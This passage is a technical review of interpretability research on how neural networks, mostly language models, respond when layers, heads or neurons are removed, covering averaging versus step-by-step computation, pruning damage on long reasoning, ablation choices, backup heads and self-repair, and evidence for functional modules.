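If layers work by composition, easy tokens should stop changing early while harder ones keep changing. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this in the model Pythia-410m. The first and last layers rotated the residual stream sharply, but the middle layers rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. The other tokens hardly changed in the middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the stream less, by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth.

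Averaging and step-by-step computation both predict small, even changes, but they predict different losses as depth grows. Suppose a network has ℓ layers. In averaging, each layer supplies 1/ℓ of the total change, with an error eᵢ, so the final error is

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_ℓ)/ℓ

If the errors are independent and similar in size, this average is typically proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near the best possible output, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/ℓ.

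In step-by-step computation, each layer takes a straight step of length about 1/ℓ along a curved path and misses the path by about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, ℓ of them add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ³. In the worst case, the errors all point the same way and add up to 1/ℓ, so the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ².

Doubling the depth should therefore halve this part of the loss under averaging, but cut it to an eighth, or at worst a quarter, under step-by-step computation. Liu and colleagues tested this on about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, language models of many shapes and sizes. They fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data. The depth term fell as 1/ℓ^1.2 (±0.3 in the exponent), much closer to the prediction for averaging.

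The exponent is not decisive, because step-by-step computation would also produce a loss proportional to 1/ℓ while training is incomplete and the error comes mainly from steps the layers have not yet learned well. Liu and colleagues saw this in small networks trained to imitate a deeper one. When the deeper network's answers followed a smooth path but were sharply peaked, the exponent stayed near 1 for a long time and was still rising when training stopped. They argue that fully trained language models should be past this stage.

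The directions of the updates also support averaging. Successive steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions, but neighbouring layers in the language models added vectors that were only weakly correlated. Gahtan and colleagues found correlated updates, but their main measure ignores rotation, so it can treat two layers' updates as similar even when the vectors are at right angles, as long as both layers respond to the same differences between inputs.

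Averaging would combine duplication with small contributions, since the layers would work toward the same change but each would supply only part of it. If 30 middle layers shared one change equally, removing three would leave 90% of it and removing six would leave 80%. As with the split copies described earlier, if the loss grows as the square of the error, removing six layers would raise it about four times as much as removing three, even if no other layer changed its output.

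Liu and colleagues accept that layers can do different things. They gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the model's representation of the landmark's name and restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a state in either of two groups of layers could recover the answer, "Seattle". The earlier group gathered information about the landmark, and the later group extracted the city. Averaging could take place within each group.

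Their formula also predicts that the best width and the best depth both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. In the small models that Sun, Yang and colleagues trained, the best depth grew faster, with an exponent of 0.46 instead of 0.33. This suggests that the formula leaves something out, at least for small models, but it does not refute averaging.

### Removable on which test?

If redundancy is a property of the layer itself, different tests should identify the same layers as removable. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, using three models with about eight billion parameters. They chose which layers to remove either by minimising perplexity on ordinary web text or by preserving the model's preference for correct answers to commonsense questions. They used seven search methods, from simple rankings to evolutionary search, and did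 not retrain the models.

Choosing layers by perplexity tended to remove a run of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while choosing them by commonsense questions led to more scattered removals. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with seven of its 32 layers removed, including Yun and colleagues' results. The accuracy column gives the average over six multiple-choice tests.

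| How the seven layers were chosen | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 6.2 | 75.9% |
| ShortGPT (Yun and colleagues) | 63.4 | – |
| Groups of similar layers (Yun and colleagues) | 27.9 | – |
| Perplexity on web text, greedy search (Kim and colleagues) | 13.1 | 57.1% |
| Commonsense questions, greedy search (Kim and colleagues) | 645.6 | 61.0% |

The last two rows differ almost fiftyfold in perplexity but by only four points in accuracy. The model in the last row still chose between answers fairly well but predicted ordinary text very badly. Whether a layer can be removed can evidently depend on what the model is used for.

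Kim and colleagues conclude that a layer's redundancy depends on the test used to measure it. Their evidence is stronger for perplexity than for accuracy. Changing the criterion moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5 points. They also changed the text and the objective together, so it is unclear which mattered more. They ran each experiment with only one random seed.

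The search methods often selected different layers even when the criterion stayed the same. In Qwen3-8B, the seven methods each removed seven layers to minimise perplexity. Together they selected 19 different layers, and no layer appeared in all seven sets. Some sets were clearly worse than others, but several gave similar perplexities. We would expect this if many layers were roughly interchangeable, as in averaging, but it is harder to explain if a few particular layers do nothing.

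### Costs that short tests miss

Multiple-choice accuracy can make a damaged model look better than it is, because random guessing gets some answers right. On Kim and colleagues' six tests, guessing would average about 37.5%. When Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 57.1%, it kept three-quarters of its original accuracy but only about half of its advantage over guessing.

Removing layers harms long reasoning much more than short question answering. Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on MMLU, which has short multiple-choice questions, and on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition math problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve. Accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but accuracy on AIME was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

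Wang and colleagues also varied how many tokens the models could use for reasoning. Qwen3-8B still mostly benefited from a higher token limit with one layer removed, but gained little from it with two or three removed. Losing even one layer badly affected s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model. When they removed its layers one at a time, almost every layer mattered on AIME.

The damaged models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an output as looping if the same 30-word sequence appeared in it at least ten times. The share of looping outputs from s1.1-7B rose from 30% to 83% after ShortGPT removed one layer. In one case, the model correctly found the prime number that a problem required, then repeated the same statement about it without reaching the next step. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated verbatim loops but did not restore the original reasoning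 performance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on a much larger scale might restore it.

A layer that contributes slightly to every token can look dispensable on short questions but essential on long ones. A larger drop in accuracy on long reasoning problems therefore doesn't show that the missing layers were specialised for reasoning. Suppose removing a layer adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step. Accuracy on a one-step question then falls by about one percentage point, but a 100-step solution avoids such a mistake only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

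Neuron pruning causes similar hidden damage. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) removed MLP neurons from models specialised for mathematics and programming. They compared each neuron's average activity on the model's subject with its activity on general questions and conversation, and removed the neurons whose activity was most skewed towards the general material.

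Siam and colleagues removed a quarter of the MLP neurons from their seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its accuracy on a set of school-level word problems fell from 94.5% to 82.9%, while the share of outputs that ended in a loop or failed to stop rose from 0.5% to 46%. An answer still counted as correct if it appeared before the loop began, so accuracy did not reflect much of the damage. Brief retraining reduced the rate of these failures to 6%. When the researchers instead removed the roughly 10% of neurons that most favoured mathematics, performance collapsed completely, whereas removing a similar number that least favoured it lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. These figures come from single runs.

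Removing neurons can also reduce accuracy on a few kinds of input while barely changing the average. Nanda and colleagues warn that using a subset of neurons can widen the differences in accuracy between classes of image. If a class makes up 1% of a test and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by half a percentage point. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could mistake the neurons needed to recognize that class for redundant ones.

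### What replaces the missing component

Most of these experiments delete components or set their outputs to zero. Replacing the outputs with other values can change which components appear most important. Suppose a network's output is the sum of three components, u, v and w, and the experimenter replaces each one in turn and measures the average absolute change in the output.

| Component | Its output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
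|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | always 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 1.5 or −1.5, equally often | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| w | 10 on one input in ten, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks u first, although u carries no information about the input. Mean ablation and resample ablation rank w first. Mean ablation replaces w with its average of 1, which introduces a small error on the nine inputs in ten where w should be 0. Resample ablation sometimes replaces a 0 with a 10, or a 10 with a 0. Optimal ablation replaces w with 0 and ranks v first.

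The comparison also depends on how the experimenter measures damage. With squared error instead, resampling would do exactly twice as much damage as mean ablation in this network, because the inserted value would vary as much as the one it replaced.

The right choice depends on the purpose of the experiment. An engineer can delete u and adjust a later bias, as with the constant unit described earlier, so pruning heads and layers without this correction may underestimate how much of a network can be removed. Nanda and colleagues' probes avoid this problem because each probe learns its own bias, which can replace any constant that the missing neurons supplied.

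A replacement can also preserve more of a layer than a constant does. LaCo, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' study, merges a layer's weights into those of a neighbour instead of discarding them. After Qwen3-8B lost one layer this way, 3% of its outputs looped, compared with 40% under ShortGPT and 53% after removing a layer from the end of the network. In s1.1-7B, however, 77% of outputs still looped after merging. The methods also choose layers differently, so the gap in Qwen3-8B cannot be attributed to merging alone.

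## Removing components together: backups and compensation

The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Researchers found them while studying a narrow task, indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right.

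### Name movers and their backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. Three name-mover heads write the correct name to the output, while S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one. Ablating the name movers made some other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers, contribute more to the correct name.

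A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The margin on this task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Gong and colleagues measured an average margin of 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John". Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, so "Mary" was still about 10 times as likely. From this result alone, the name movers would seem prunable on this task.

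Eight backup heads account for much of this resilience. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit margin from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If contributions to the margin were additive, this ratio would be 1.

Unlike the backup in the tiny network (e), these heads were not silent in the intact model, since they already contributed 0.57.

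### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the layer's output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

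They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output changes but all later layers keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when the later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be larger because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information.

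The difference between the two is the compensatory effect, which sums the changes in the later layers' own direct effects:

total effect = direct effect + compensatory effect

Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball". Removing the layer has a direct effect of −2. If later layers then add 1.4 more than before, the total effect is −0.6. The later layers have compensated for 70% of the direct effect, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers. At layer 23, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance.

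The compensation came from later attention layers and late MLP layers. In the examples McGrath and colleagues examined closely, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. For instance, attention layer 20 contributed more when attention layer 18 was removed. In the intact model, late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token, an effect the paper calls erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less. For ablations at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

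The paper uses two toy formulas to show why the distinction between erasure and self-repair matters. Let a component's output be x, which normally equals u. Under erasure, a later component outputs −x, so the sum is zero whether or not x is removed. Under self-repair, a later component outputs nothing while x is present and u when x is missing, so the sum is always u. The total effect of removing x is zero in both cases, but the network contains a spare only under self-repair.

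### Rescaling and opposing neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for erasure in individual neurons. They resample-ablated a late attention head in the small model Pythia-160M on ordinary text and recorded the direct effects of neurons in the last MLP layer. The neuron that did most to restore the output usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model, and that effect became less negative after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always had a positive effect, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed the neuron's negative effect.

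Rushing and Nanda also attribute part of self-repair to the rescaling step that transformers apply before computing the logits, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component often makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less than before.

Suppose the stream has length 5 and extends 3 units in the direction that favours "Mary", and one head supplies 2 of those units. After rescaling, the signal for "Mary" is 3/5 = 0.6. Without the head, 1 unit remains and the length falls to √17, or about 4.12, so the signal is 0.24. If the length had stayed at 5, the signal would have been 0.20. Rescaling therefore restores about 11% of the loss, even though no other component changes its output.

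Rescaling does not explain most of the compensation in the two 2026 studies that checked it. When Gong and colleagues fixed the rescaling factors at their values in the intact model, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues studied a different task in larger models and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited.

### Conditional co-ablation

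Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups without knowing in advance which heads they are. The experimenter supplies a set S of main components, such as the three name movers, and tests every other component u in five steps:

1. Run the intact network and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate u alone. Its effect is δ(u) = z₀ − z(u).
3. Restore u, ablate S and record the new logits, z(S).
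4. Ablate u as well as S. Its effect is now δ(u|S) = z(S) − z(S and u).
5. Subtract the size of the first effect from the size of the second.

The score is therefore

comp(u) = size of δ(u|S) − size of δ(u)

The "size" is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This variance is then averaged over inputs and positions. If two tokens each have probability 1/2 and their logits change by +1 and −1, the size is 1. If both logits change by +1, the size is 0, because the probabilities stay the same. A component whose contribution adds to the others' has the same effect in both conditions, so its score is 0 even if it is important.

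Gong and colleagues' proof, mentioned in the first section, shows that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can match on three measurements in the intact network: the unit's activity, the slope of the output with respect to that activity, and the effect of removing the unit alone.

A small change to network (e) gives an example. Let y = u + v + n, where u = 1, v = ReLU(1 − u) and n is a dead unit that always outputs 0. In the intact network, v and n both have an activity of 0 and a slope of 1, and removing either leaves y unchanged. Removing u raises v to 1. Removing v as well then lowers y from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

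Their second result connects the score to the joint-removal test in the first section, which measures the interaction between two units. Larger groups have further interactions that tests on smaller groups cannot detect. For example, one candidate and three name movers have seven interactions that involve the candidate and at least one name mover: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Removing all three name movers changes the candidate's effect by exactly the sum of these seven, so the experimenter does not have to measure them separately.

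On the name-mover task, Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads and checked how well each ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best single-head score from the intact model | 0.665 |
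| Size of each head's effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Co-activation, which looks for heads that are active together | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The result depended on which heads the researchers removed first. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the name movers and lay at similar depths. When they removed each of the 16 closest matches instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to 0.40 on average, so general damage to the model does not explain the ranking.

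Co-activation did almost as well without removing anything, so a researcher can find these particular backups by comparing heads in the intact model. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers measurements of one unit at a time.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups repair the damage when the name movers are removed. They held the top eight heads in their ranking at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 ± 0.37 when eight random heads were held fixed. Holding the eight documented backups fixed lowered it by only 0.57, so the documented list may leave out some heads that take part in the repair.

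The evidence from other settings is weaker. Conditional co-ablation scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of circuit, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads that the method selected to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next-best heads of the same kind, which is a harder comparison.

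### Compensation as a standing opposition

In an October 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that the compensating parts oppose the main component all along.

To test this, they had to vary the main component's signal gradually. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical, and asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core to chosen values and expressed each value v as a dose on the scale described in the first section:

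λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the core's natural values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of +1 therefore leaves the core at its natural value, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m = 4 and Δ = −4, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. Zero ablation here inserts a signal for the wrong answer that is twice as strong as the natural signal. If the two activities are 4.2 and 3.8, zero ablation gives a dose of −20.

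At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution E of a later neuron or other small direction in the weights. They replaced its activity with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts disappeared. Their proposed law is

E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the rate at which the contribution changes with that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if γ is negative, so that its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive. For example, a direction with own = 1 and γ = −3 has a contribution of −2 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1.

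Of the 81 directions the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked it at +½ and −½, where the typical prediction was off by 9% of the direction's range. This is fairly good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal falls below a threshold, although the researchers accept that another smooth curve might fit as well.

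They also compared the slopes with the weights. A direction tended to have a steeper slope if it read from nearly the same direction in the residual stream that the core wrote to. The rank correlation was 0.73 over all 81 directions. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation, but the same alignment predicted a direction's ordinary contribution about as well as it predicted the slope.

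On the name-mover task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law in a narrow range of cases. Apart from the ten heads in GPT-2 small, they studied only true-or-false verdicts at one answer position. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. They chose the 81 directions because the directions' weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. In models with two core neurons, applying low doses to both at once could move the later directions by more than the sum of the separate responses. They attribute the excess to the signal that the second core neuron still carries when only the first is changed.

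### Telling the two accounts apart

Much of the existing evidence fits both accounts. Gong and colleagues found that the backup name movers' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the name movers were removed. If that removal counts as a dose of 0, the affine law describes the same change with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11. The backups' contribution may have tripled, or it may have been 1.68 all along, with the name movers cancelling 1.11 of it until they were removed. A straight line fits any two measurements, so we cannot use these numbers to choose between the two descriptions.

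Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers progressively and found that the backups' response grew with each step. This is evidence against a single switch, but the response of a graded backup, such as the one in network (e), would also grow with each step.

Ahmad and colleagues used only doses at or below the natural value of +1, and a higher dose would be more informative. If the name movers wrote a stronger signal than usual, a standing opposition should counter it more strongly, and the backups' contribution should fall below 0.57 along the same line. A backup that is already at its lowest output cannot fall further, so its line should bend at the natural value. The increase would have to be small, because large changes in either direction may saturate the response.

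Researchers could also remove all three name mover heads together in small steps and measure each of the eight backup heads separately. If a backup's response stayed flat at first and then rose, that would indicate recruitment. Averaging over the backups could hide this pattern, because heads that switch on at different thresholds would together look like a gradual response.

Which components count as spare depends on which account is right. If the compensating components were already opposing the removed component before its removal, they were active in the intact network, and it would be wrong to call them idle.

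### Groups that matter more than their members

Other studies from 2026 found groups of heads that did little damage when most of them were removed one at a time, but great damage when they were removed together. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They showed each model pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour each object usually is. They kept the cases that the model answered correctly, zeroed a group of heads that promote the remembered colour, and counted how often the answer switched to the colour in the picture.

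| Model | Heads in the group | Answers switched by removing the group | Answers switched by the most effective single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

For 85.5% of the answers that the group of heads switched in Qwen-VL 7B, no single head could cause the switch alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model depended less on its most effective head, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

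These results do not show that the heads compensate for one another. An answer switches only when the margin falls below zero, so the count leaves out any drop too small to switch the answer. Components whose contributions simply add up can therefore look like backups for one another, as in the thin-share network. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing single heads lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, which fits this explanation.

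Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, reports a similar contrast in GPT-2 small. Using only the weights, Wang grouped the heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. One group of 30 heads included all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original.

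Holding the outputs of all 30 heads constant removed 94.7% of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size and depth. Holding only the five induction heads constant removed 60.8%. Wang ran the group ablation in six models in total, and describes the other 25 heads in GPT-2 small as redundant machinery that has almost no effect when ablated one head at a time.

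The percentages could also reflect small contributions that add up across the 25 heads. Together these heads account for the remaining 33.9 percentage points, or about 1.4 each, so each could look nearly inert when removed alone. Ablating all 25 while leaving the induction heads intact would help to distinguish additive contributions from backup behavior. If the loss is about 34%, the contributions add up. If it is much smaller, the 25 heads matter mainly when the induction heads are missing, as backups would.

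Removing components together can also produce interactions in the opposite direction. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings across 11 models. In one case it removed 101 heads from Llama-2-13B-chat, which then produced only fragments of the Cinderella story.

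Restoring a single head ended the aphasia-like output for a median of 83% of the heads in a set. But restoring one of these heads mostly made the output worse, as 80% of the resulting texts were scrambled and only 13% resembled normal speech.

This is weak evidence that the heads form a natural unit. The search kept a head in the set only if restoring it made the output miss the target, so it selected sets in which nearly every member matters. Disturbing the damaged model in a random direction undid the effect almost as often. The aphasia-like output seems to depend on a specific combination of damage that almost any further change disrupts.

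### Robustness or by-product?

Compensation has no obvious use in a finished model, because nobody removes its heads during normal operation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues suggested that the backups come from dropout, which would favour networks that still work when parts are missing.

Dropout cannot be the whole explanation. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout or random layer skipping, and the model still compensated strongly for missing layers. McGrath and colleagues regard this as disproving the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Measuring its contribution would require models that differ only in dropout, whereas GPT-2 small and Chinchilla also differ in size, training data and much else.

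McGrath and colleagues conjecture that compensation results from what they call natural dropout. If an update occasionally breaks a component during training, a network that tolerates the loss would do better than one that does not. Compensation would then be an adaptation to training, with no benefit afterwards. They present no direct evidence for this.

Ordinary training would have trouble producing a perfectly dormant backup. The training loss depends only on the network's actual output, not on what a unit would do after an ablation that never happens. Training can therefore shape a backup only if it affects the output on at least some training inputs. The backup name movers might be the main source of the answer in sentences where the three name movers write only a weak signal. They would then be ordinary heads with overlapping functions, and their role as backups would be a side effect.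 McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same heads compensate in different contexts.

Other forms of compensation look more clearly like by-products. Rescaling magnifies whatever remains in the residual stream, regardless of why something is missing. Opposing neurons and heads may be useful in the intact model, for example by keeping predictions from becoming overconfident. Ahmad and colleagues cite work by McDougall and colleagues on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. When an ablation weakens the prediction, such a head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect without any mechanism for repair.

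Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in versions of their four models not yet trained to follow instructions, so the compensation arises while the models learn to predict text. This does not show whether training directly favours compensation. If the natural-dropout conjecture is right, noisier training, which breaks components more often, should produce stronger compensation.

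## Comparing removal across tasks: the evidence for modules

A component that does nothing on one task may be essential on another. In network (c) of the first section, researchers could distinguish the idle unit from a dead one only by testing the network on a second task. Similarly, if a component matters on task A, the network may need it only for that task or for every task. To find a module, researchers therefore have to remove the same components and test the network on at least two kinds of task.

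### Structural and functional modules

"Module" has two meanings here. A structural module is a group of components connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. A functional module, the sense used so far, is a group that the network needs for one kind of task and not for others. The two do not always coincide. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites work by Béna and Goodman in which groups did not always have separate functions, even when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

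The best evidence for functional modules is a double dissociation, a standard that comes from research on brain damage. Removing one group of components, P, harms task A but not task B, and removing another group, Q, harms task B but not task A. One of these results alone is not enough, because task A may just be more fragile. Suppose ten components serve both tasks equally, but task A fails if the network loses two of them and task B fails only if it loses six. Removing three then ruins task A and spares task B. This difference in fragility cannot also explain a second removal that ruins task B and spares task A.

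Even a double dissociation can exaggerate how separate two groups are. Suppose P supplies 70% of the signal for task A and 30% of the signal for task B, and Q supplies the rest. If the network answers correctly whenever more than half of the signal remains, removing P makes it fail only task A, and removing Q makes it fail only task B. The two groups look completely separate, although each supplies 30% of the signal for the other's task.

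### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph in which neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. In convolutional networks, whose neurons are grouped into channels, the points were the channels. An algorithm then divided the points into twelve clusters, and the researchers scored the division by its normalised cut:

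n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the cluster, so each internal connection counts twice. If a cluster has internal connections of total strength 4 and external connections of total strength 2, its term in the n-cut is 2/(2 × 4 + 2) = 0.2. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

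Any network with uneven weights will have some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. The table gives averages over five training runs. The first two rows are for fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, and the others are for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The pruned networks had 90% of their weights removed during further training.

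| Network | n-cut after training | n-cut after shuffling | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The digit networks were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles, but the clusters were far from isolated. Dividing the n-cut by twelve gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leaves the cluster. This share was 74% in the pruned digit networks and 70% with dropout, compared with 77% after shuffling in both cases. Six large classifiers trained by other researchers on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles,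 but the difference could be tiny. In ResNet-50, the share was 34.4%, compared with 34.9% after shuffling.

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than their shuffles, sometimes by a wide margin. The plain networks had about the same n-cut as untrained ones, so the unusual figures are the shuffles' very low n-cuts. This may be because training left a few very large weights, which can tie small groups of channels together when shuffling moves them to random places. Filan and colleagues saw something similar in some digit networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, where small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. If this is the reason, the comparison reflects the spread of the weights more than the presence of modules.

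The clusters in the digit networks seem to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. It could not learn the labels, and none of ten pruned networks was more clustered than copies of itself with shuffled weights. With only 3,000 such images and more training, the network memorised the labels, and all ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled copies.

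It is less clear that the clusters divide the work. In one test, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and report the last digit of the sum. Compared with their shuffled versions, these networks were more clusterable than networks that saw the same digit twice, as one would expect if separate clusters processed the two halves. But another test mixed images of digits with images of vertical lines. If each kind of image had its own region of the network, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either kind alone. Instead, the n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

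An n-cut also leaves out the components that seem most useless. Pruning often disconnects some neurons completely, and Filan and colleagues dropped these before looking for clusters.

### Grouping units by their inputs or their effects

Lange and colleagues looked for functional groups directly in small fully connected networks by measuring how similar pairs of units were and grouping similar units together. Their upstream measures compared what drives the units, such as whether their activity rises and falls together across inputs. Their downstream measures compared the units' effects, such as whether small changes in their activity move the network's outputs in similar directions.

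Measures of the same type usually agreed about which units belonged together, but upstream and downstream measures produced quite different groups. This can happen when one unit detects a loop at the top of a digit, another detects a loop at the bottom, and both raise the score for "8". An upstream measure may separate these units, while a downstream measure groups them together. Whether a network contains a certain module therefore depends on whether the module's units are supposed to share inputs or effects.

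Dropout greatly increased modularity in these networks, just as it increased clusterability in the digit networks. Dropout may encourage a division of labour, but it may also encourage redundant representations, so some of the extra modularity could be duplication. A set of identical units is a perfect cluster by any of these measures, because its members have the same inputs and can have the same effects.

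Csordás and colleagues (2021) worked with individual weights instead of units. They froze a trained network's weights and, for each function, learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Comparing the masks for two functions shows how many weights they share. But learning a mask is itself a kind of training, so it can find a set of weights that performs a function on its own even if the intact network also relies on other weights. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the cases in which modularity emerged without anyone building it in.

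### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, using 46 tasks and six language models. The models came from four families and had 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people.

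Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every MLP neuron, the researchers calculated

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × slope

The slope measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and the slope is 0.1, the score is 0.15. The score estimates how much the preference would fall if the neuron took its activation from the alternative. The researchers measured activations at the last token before the answer and added up the scores over all the pairs in a task. They then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

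The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

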